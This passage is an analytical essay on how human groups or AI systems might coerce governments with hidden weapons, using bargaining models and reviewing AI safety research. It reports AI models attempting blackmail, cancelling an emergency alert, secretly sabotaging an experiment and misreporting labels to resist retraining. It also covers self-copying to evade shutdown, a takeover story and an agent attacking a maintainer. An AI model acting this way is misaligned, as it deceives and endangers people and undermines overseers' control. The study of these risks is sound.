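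Announcing an unfinished weapon would also be dangerous for the group. North Korea's army protected Yongbyon during negotiations, but a group with no finished weapon and no army has little to deter a raid. The police would have every reason to act before the group became more dangerous. Even Iran, which had missiles and controlled its own territory, suffered two rounds of bombing while it had no nuclear weapon.

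The bargains that worked for a time also relied on things that only a state could offer. Inspectors could live beside North Korea's reactor, and the Americans could send its government oil and raise complaints with it. If the freeze broke down, everyone knew whom to hold responsible. A group that let inspectors watch its workshop would reveal where it was hiding.

Iran's missing stock could still affect how governments judge a threat from someone else. When the employee in North Carolina sent his vial of uranium in 1979, the plant could check its inventory and confirm that some was missing. Inspectors cannot do the same for Iran's uranium. In June 2026 the IAEA said it could not give any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*. If a group claimed to have some of it, officials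 would find the claim harder to dismiss because inspectors could not tell them whether any was gone.

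## How an AI-directed coercer would differ from a human group

A group that claimed to have some of Iran's uranium could use an AI system to write its messages, run its negotiations and plan how to evade the search, while people still chose the demand and decided whether to carry out the threat. An AI system might instead make threats for its own aims, and some of the people working for it might not know that their employer was a machine. Both would be AI-directed coercers, but only the human group's decision-makers would have to worry about prison or death.

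*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats human groups and AI systems outside human control as separate dangers. AI could supply the expertise that a group like Aum Shinrikyo lacked. An AI system that escaped human control could copy itself into scattered data centres, steal money online as North Korea has done, and blackmail people who opposed it. No AI system is known to have made a mass-casualty threat for its own aims, so any comparison rests on arguments, models and fiction.

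### A human group with AI help

AI help would affect e, the target's belief in the weapon, in two opposing ways. It would make hoaxes more convincing, because anyone could produce a plausible technical message, so such a message would be weaker evidence of a real weapon. In the earlier example, evidence that only one hoaxer in twenty could supply raised the chance that the weapon was real from 1 in 350 to a little over 5 percent. If AI let half of all hoaxers supply it, the chance would rise only to about 0.6 percent. But AI might help more groups get real weapons. If it also made real holders five times as common among the people who write such letters, the chance would be just under 3 percent.

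It is uncertain how much AI helps novices in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some leading AI systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, but answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. The one randomised laboratory trial with novices, published in 2026, found that those with AI help were not significantly more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate what later ones can do. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a 2025 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet judged that AI did not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, but warned that this might soon change. The bargaining argument therefore assumes a capability that this evidence does not establish.

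AI may help a group most by letting it stay small. Suppose each member has a 2 percent chance of informing the police or giving the plot away. A group of twenty then has about a 33 percent chance of a leak, and a group of five about 10 percent. The group might still expose itself by using a commercial AI service, because the company could notice the plot.

The group could also try to raise r, its resolve as the target judges it, by giving the AI control of a dead hand. The target would still wonder whether the group could overrule the AI. The target might also try to trick the AI, since AI systems remain vulnerable to clever manipulation (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

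### Copies protect the AI more than the weapon

A government can weaken a human group by arresting its leaders, but an AI acting for itself could spread copies through the internet like a computer virus, so deleting one copy would achieve little. If ten copies were running and investigators had a 90 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only about a 35 percent chance of finding all ten.

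Copying itself protects an AI from punishment more than it protects the weapon from a search, and s is the chance of finding or stopping the weapon. An AI cannot send a physical weapon over the internet. People or robots have to guard and release it, and investigators can look for them as they would for a human group. If investigators find the only weapon, the threat ends even if every copy of the AI survives.

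Investigators could also look for the AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, much as they track material for nuclear weapons. This would help against an AI that needed thousands of them, but less against one that could run on a few ordinary computers.

An AI might ease the control problem that Ackerman describes by leaving a copy of itself, with the same aims, in charge of the weapon. The copy would still need to know whether the target had complied. If it stayed in contact, investigators might trace its messages. If it relied on the news, the government could plant a false report of compliance. A copy small enough to run on a hidden computer might also have worse judgement than the original.

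### What an AI would lose by striking

Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs the likely losses and changes its behaviour. They think such an AI is unlikely to share those incentives, and that sanctions, legal penalties and even force might lose their effect once it could copy itself and secure its own computers and energy.

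In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also doubt that threats of punishment would do much to deter an AI, but for a different reason. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. A company would rather have an AI that shares more of its goals, so an AI that shares only some of them should expect the company to switch it off or reprogram it. An AI that already expects this has little more to lose by breaking the rules.

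These explanations suggest different remedies. If the AI cannot be punished, the government can only search for it and defend against it. If it expects punishment whatever it does, offering it a way to survive would give it something to lose. The second explanation seems to better fit an AI that wants to bargain, because an AI that makes demands must care about something humans can give or withhold.

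Such an AI could have reason to avoid deletion without fearing death as people do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* relies on the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, autonomy and resources. An AI with a hundred copies would lose little if one were deleted, but if all of them were, nothing would be left to pursue its goal. To deter it, the government would therefore have to convince it that investigators could find every copy.

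An AI might have more to lose than a human group from using its weapon. It needs electricity, chips and people to maintain its machines, and an attack that killed much of the population would endanger all three. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a hope that AI will keep depending on what humans supply, so that humans retain some bargaining power. As long as the AI depends on humans in this way, the target has reason to doubt that it would carry out its threat.

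That reason would weaken as machines took over more of the work, but the AI would not necessarily gain leverage. The table below applies invented percentages to the running example.

| What the AI could do without people | Would strike after a refusal | Would strike after compliance | Value of conceding | Does conceding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 5% | 1% | 10 | No |
| Keep running for a few years | 40% | 10% | 75 | Yes |
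| Replace everything people supply | 80% | 75% | 12.5 | No |

An AI would have the most leverage if it needed people for some things but not everything. If it needed them for everything, its threat would not be very credible, because carrying it out would destroy the AI too. If it needed nobody, the threat would be credible, but the target would have less reason to comply, because the AI might attack anyway to stop people from getting in its way. Volpe describes a similar middle range for nuclear programmes, in which they give states the most leverage.

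Goldstein suggests that humans could also give AI systems something to lose by granting them physical territory. Warring states often limit a conflict by leaving each other's cities alone or stopping at a border. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have no matching limits to respect. Granting it territory might make it more cautious, but would also give it a place to build things that humans would struggle to inspect.

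### Whether the promise would bind every copy

An unknown human group has no record of keeping promises to its victims, but the target can compare it with other kidnappers and extortionists. No AI has made and kept a bargain of this kind. The target would also have to ask which copies of the AI had made the promise. If ten copies could each use the weapon and each had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the promise, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 40 percent.

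Identical copies might not act independently. If they reason in the same way from the same information, they may all keep the promise or all break it, and the chance of a breach stays near 5 percent. Copies would become less alike as they learned different things, and an AI might replace itself with an improved version that did not consider itself bound by the old bargain. The target would then need a promise from the successors as well.

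Copying could also help the target in a way that has no parallel among human groups. If the AI had escaped from a company that still had its own copy, officials could put that copy through hundreds of imagined refusals and concessions and estimate r and q from how often it chose to strike. But Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. The escaped copy might also have changed since it left.

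The AI would have similar doubts about the people it was bargaining with. Salib and Goldstein consider whether humans could make peace by promising never to switch an AI off without good reason, and conclude that humans could not credibly commit to keeping that promise as AI became more capable. An AI that agreed to surrender its weapon would therefore need the same kind of assurance as a human group would.

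### Demands that are hard to take back

A terrorist group might demand the release of a prisoner or a withdrawal of troops. An AI acting for its own aims would be more likely to demand things that would help it pursue any aim, such as more computing power or freedom from shutdown. Meeting these demands would strengthen the coercer, which makes C, the loss from conceding, hard to estimate.

In the first row of the original table, conceding is worth 60 and costs 50. Suppose the AI asks for computing power that would help it hide the weapon, and that this cuts the target's chance of stopping an attack from 50 to 20 percent. The AI is no more likely to break its promise than before, but the remaining danger rises from 40 to 64. Conceding is now worth 36, less than its cost of 50, so the target should refuse.

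Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to describe this problem, with two sides that can either divide something or fight over it. In his example, a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 40 percent by fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Such a bargain may not last if one side is growing stronger.

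Suppose the two sides have to divide the same amount each year for eleven years. If humans fight now, they can expect 40 percent a year, or 4.4 years' worth in total. If they make peace and the AI's chance of winning a war rises to 90 percent after the first year, the AI could then expect 72 percent a year by fighting and would accept no less. Humans could keep at most 28 percent in each of the remaining ten years. Even if the AI gave up everything in the first year, humans would get only 3.8 years' worth in total, so they would do better to fight at once. The AI could promise to take less later, but nothing would enforce that promise.

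The example assumes that AI systems will gain strength very quickly, which may be wrong. But if an AI demanded computing power or the right to improve itself, meeting the demand would directly make it stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would give the AI some increase in power. Similarly, a bargain in which the AI accepted an off-switch would directly weaken it.

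Some versions of these demands would be easier to reverse. A government could let the AI use computers in a government data centre and cut the power if it broke the agreement, much as the United States sent North Korea fuel oil in instalments that it could stop. The AI would therefore have reason to insist on computers that nobody else controlled. Freedom from shutdown would be harder still to grant, because the AI could not be sure that humans had given up every way to switch it off.

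### Promises written into a program

In theory, software might resolve the assurance dilemma. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. He called a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium.

Suppose two players each get 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary game played once, both should attack, since attacking scores higher whatever the other does. But a player could instead submit a program that attacks unless the two players' programs are identical. If both submit this program, both get 3. A player who switched to a different program would be attacked and get 1 at most.

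A coercer could use the same idea to make a conditional threat, with a program that would strike if the target refused and disarm the weapon if the target complied. A target that could read the program and knew it controlled the weapon would conclude that p was high and q was zero. In the running example, conceding would then be worth 250, the same as with a perfectly reliable dead hand.

The target could also commit in this way. If it had already submitted a program that never gives in to threats, and the coercer could read it, the coercer would gain nothing by threatening it. The advantage may therefore go to whoever commits first, which could push both sides to commit before they have thought carefully or learned what the other has done. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. If each side had an independent 30 percent chance of binding itself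 without knowing what the other had done, there would be a 9 percent chance that both did, and the coercer would then have to strike because the target could not concede.

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems hope that better tools will make some commitments checkable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes methods for reading an AI's internal workings, and extra training that gives an AI a surrogate goal, which is something harmless that it cares about as much as it cares about what its owner values. A coercer might then threaten the harmless thing instead. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI could help countries make binding commitments, which would open new opportunities for both cooperation and coercion.

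These methods are more plausible between developers who let each other inspect their systems than between a government and a hidden coercer. The behaviour of most advanced AI systems depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can yet reliably work out from those numbers what a system will do in a new situation. Even if someone could, the government would have to know that the program it had examined was the one controlling the weapon, that no other copy could use the weapon, and that the AI would not replace the program afterwards.

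Some chips can certify which software they are running, but the coercer would have the chip and could tamper with it. Inspecting the machine would raise the disclosure problem again, because the government would have to find the machine and might then find the weapon too. The AI could send the government a copy of the program, but that would show only that such a program existed.

Imperfect proof could still be useful to the coercer. Suppose the target thought there was a 50% chance that the conditional program controlled the weapon and a 50% chance that the AI in the last row of the table did, which would probably attack anyway. Conceding would be worth about 131 to the target, well above the 50 it would lose by conceding. However, a hidden AI would find it hard to provide even that much proof.

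### Clymer's scenario

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Clymer, is a story in which an AI obtains biological weapons but does not use them to make a threat. Clymer calls it his "worst nightmare" and not a prediction. In it, the fictional company OpenEye develops a system called U3 that secretly acquires goals of its own. U3 spreads to other countries, hides its intentions from the people who test it, and gets workers who think they are looking for a medical cure to help develop biological weapons.

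U3 keeps the weapons secret. It tricks the United States and China into a war so they will use up many of their missiles, then releases the weapons without warning. It contacts world leaders only after a fifth of the world's population has died, and offers vaccines and resistant crops to those who surrender. Russia tests samples, finds they work and accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer and fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities.

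Up to this point, the plot resembles the main equilibrium in Ellingsen's game, in which groups with weapons attack without warning. The attack then puts U3 in a much better position to coerce, because nobody doubts that the weapon exists. U3 also does not have to convince anyone that it would strike after a refusal, because people will go on dying unless U3 helps them. Schelling recommended this kind of compellence.

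The offer still has weaknesses. Some governments refuse partly because they do not trust a machine that is killing their people. The samples show that the vaccine works, but not whether U3 will keep supplying it or how U3 will treat a country after taking it over. Russia's surrender also makes it a target for countries that are still fighting, so q includes harm from others.

U3 depends on people for years after the attack. It vaccinates chosen helpers in advance and has them run its production lines, and robots do not outnumber its human workers until 2031. An AI that could arrange this might accept enormous losses among everyone else, so its need for human labour protects only the people who are useful to it, and only for as long as they are useful.

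The story shows how the parts could fit together but is not evidence that they would. Clymer says that his guesses about what would happen are probably "wildly off" and that he had not studied biology seriously since high school. The plot also gives U3 abilities far beyond any human expert's, which let it overcome most obstacles. A weaker AI might be more likely to bargain because it could not count on winning.

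### Whether an AI would do better without threats

Threatening governments would reveal that a hostile AI existed, a serious drawback for a system that gains from secrecy. Officials might search data centres, cut off suspected copies and treat every similar system as an enemy. Clymer's AI therefore spends months building trust. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an AI far cleverer than people might simply persuade them to leave it running. They also mention that it could seek leverage by stealing sensitive information or breaking into critical computer systems. Unlike a single mass-casualty weapon, those methods would let the AI make small threats repeatedly.

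An AI might gain power without any plan to take it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armies could hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their competitors were doing the same, until nobody could switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or weakening national defence. An AI in that position would be much more secure against shutdown than one that had hidden a weapon and made a demand, because people would protect it for their own sake.

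Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could make peace more attractive than fighting. They want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell its work, perhaps a new medical treatment, for computing power. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the injured side might not survive to sue. But each side would gain from many small exchanges and would lose all future ones if it attacked.

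In the game above, each player gets 3 when neither attacks. If trade added 5 to that, each would get 8 from peace, twice what a player gets by attacking a peaceful opponent. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Trade would also make an AI's mass-casualty threat harder to believe, since carrying it out would destroy a valuable relationship.

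*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a related proposal, which it calls a Synthetic Social Contract. AI systems would own the computing power they need and the data that defines them, and the contract would protect them from each other and from humans. The weakness of both proposals is that trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to offer for longer than many expect, because even an AI that was better than them at everything might gain by leaving them some work and concentrating on what it did best. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* is less hopeful.

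If AI became far stronger than humans, it would have little need for threats or trade. Goldstein introduced his paper on the online forum LessWrong in a post titled *Will AI and humanity go to war*, where a commenter objected that working out how ants might negotiate with humans solves only a small part of the ants' survival problem. In the paper, Goldstein accepts the comparison and limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human power. Coercion with a hidden weapon would make most sense for a system in that range, strong enough to hurt a state badly but not strong enough to ignore it.

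An AI coercer would often do better to wait, particularly if it expected to grow stronger. But an AI that expected its owner to replace it soon would have less to lose by revealing itself, and it might make a demand even if it thought the government would probably refuse.

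## How language models behave in tests that allow threats

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 language models from several developers. Language models are the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model played "Alex", an assistant that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down and replace it later that day.

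In the main version, the researchers also told the model to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system favoured a more global outlook. Nobody told the models to threaten Kyle, but the researchers ruled out the alternatives with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which they attempted blackmail.

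| Model | Replacement and a conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both pressures, no model attempted blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent.

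These figures count attempts, so they do not show whether the threats would have worked. The threats were easier to believe than one involving a hidden weapon, because Kyle knew the affair was real and Alex could expose it by sending an email. In one message, Claude Opus 4 offered to keep the affair confidential if Kyle cancelled the shutdown. But that promise was weak, like a promise not to release stolen data, because an assistant that stayed in its job would still have the emails and could make another demand the next day.

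Some models harmed Kyle without bargaining. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once emailed his wife to create a crisis that might delay the shutdown, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once told the whole company. In a more far-fetched version, Kyle was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 canceled it in 65 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94 percent. Canceling the alert is closer to Schelling's brute force than to coercion, since Kyle's death would stop the shutdown whether or not he agreed.

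### Tests, stories and training

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21 percent of the time, and attempted blackmail in 55 percent of those runs. It wrote that it was in a test 65 percent of the time, and attempted blackmail in 6.5 percent of those runs. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would attempt blackmail in real use. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and some difference between runs might have made Claude more likely both to believe the scenario and to attempt blackmail.

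The scenario's design is a stronger reason to distrust the high rates. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often. They also put the affair and the shutdown close together, and Anthropic accepts that models may have used the affair simply because it was there. The 96 percent rate comes from a situation designed to produce blackmail, and ordinary office work would rarely leave an assistant with so few alternatives.

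In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic say they think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in fiction often do. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with almost nothing about acting through email and other tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

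Even if this role-play explanation is right, a threat made in character does the same damage as a sincere one if the model can carry it out. The Next Web (2026) makes a similar point. But role-play does make a model's behaviour harder to predict, since a different story might produce a different character.

The aims in these tests also came largely from the prompts. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked secrets to a rival company under every goal, at rates from 2 to 84 percent of runs. Serving American interests in one run and the opposite goal in another does not show that a model has a lasting aim of its own. Prompted goals are a weaker explanation for the blackmail that occurred when models faced only the threat of replacement, and some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. But trying to stay in operation for one afternoon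 is very different from keeping up a plan to coerce a government for months.

Training has since reduced misbehavior in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues' initial model misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests of this kind. Training it on examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave cut this rate to 15 percent, and examples in which the assistant also explained its values cut it to about 3 percent. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked equally well with far less material. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has a perfect score on the blackmail test.

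A perfect score on a published test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose basic training predated the 2025 study, so that training could not have included descriptions of it, but the training of newer models might have. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

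### Getting the same result without a threat

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in later models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main examples are secretly changing code, helping to hide fraud, giving false labels and coaching a person to disclose confidential information. None of these is a threat, but the researchers chose striking failures and did not measure how often newer models make threats.

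In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run, it reasoned that staff would restart the job if it cancelled it openly, so it replaced a file with zeros to make the experiment seem to succeed while changing nothing. A threat would have warned the staff and left the decision to them, but an AI that already controls the work can often get its way without their agreement.

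Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but each had only 20 runs. Zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent, by the statistical method that Lynch and colleagues use.

Another experiment found something closer to a consistent preference. The researchers asked models to label whether another AI had obeyed its instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. They told the models that the company would use a truthful label to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 faced no shutdown and had no assigned goal to defend, but it gave a false label 74 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequences, it did so only 3 percent of the time.

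The wording still mattered a great deal. With a stricter definition of obedience, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92 percent of the time. The researchers also chose cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend. The experiment suggests that a model can try to protect its preferences from later training, but here it did so by misreporting.

If a human group wants to coerce someone, a model's willingness to help may matter more than the model's own aims. In another of these simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

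### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested language models as leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each game paired two different models or two copies of the same one. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side could see the other's current choice before making its own.

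According to Payne, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and were strongly affected by small changes in how the scenario was presented. Payne's games lasted longer, so the players could build reputations and learn from each other's behaviour.

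Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. The models made 285 explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them.

That 27 percent is not a success rate like Sechser's, because an opponent could reduce its violence without meeting the demand. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the figure mostly reflects responses to that model's threats.

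Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. His count covers every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two that only threaten a larger strike, so it may include a few games in which nobody used a weapon. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes.

Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain part of it. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but deaths did not count against the winner. The models were also told that weakness would bring disaster and, in one scenario, that survival required decisive nuclear action. In the compliance condition, these rules and prompts make C, the loss from conceding, very large and give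 little weight to H, the harm from refusing.

The models still behaved very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Only some scenarios had a deadline, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

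In one of these games, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its warnings. In the same turn, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes, and the game's rule for random accidents escalated these to all-out nuclear war. Gemini's estimate of r, its opponent's resolve, was reasonable given past behaviour, but the approaching deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by waiting. A government could make the same mistake by dismissing a hidden coercer because earlier deadlines had passed without an attack.

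The comparison ends there because both sides in Payne's games had known arsenals and could escalate in small steps. He also accepts that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions about every pattern. He says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but militaries already use AI to advise human strategists. His results may therefore matter most for a leader or coercer who relies on such advice under time pressure.

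### A threat outside the laboratory

When Anthropic published its blackmail study, it knew of no similar case in real use. Lynch and colleagues describe a later incident that comes close. An autonomous AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools, proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After one of the library's maintainers rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

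No researcher had designed this dilemma, and the agent could have accepted the rejection or improved its code. The incident is therefore better evidence than the Kyle scenario that an agent may pressure someone in ordinary use. But it is a single case, and it is unclear how much the agent's owner had shaped its behaviour. The agent also targeted one person over a decision about a piece of software.

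The agent started the harm before getting its way, as Schelling said compellers often do. But unlike a navy, which can lift a blockade when the other side gives in, the agent could not make people forget an article they had read. The maintainer therefore had little to gain by accepting the code, unless he expected the agent to withdraw the article or to publish more if he refused.
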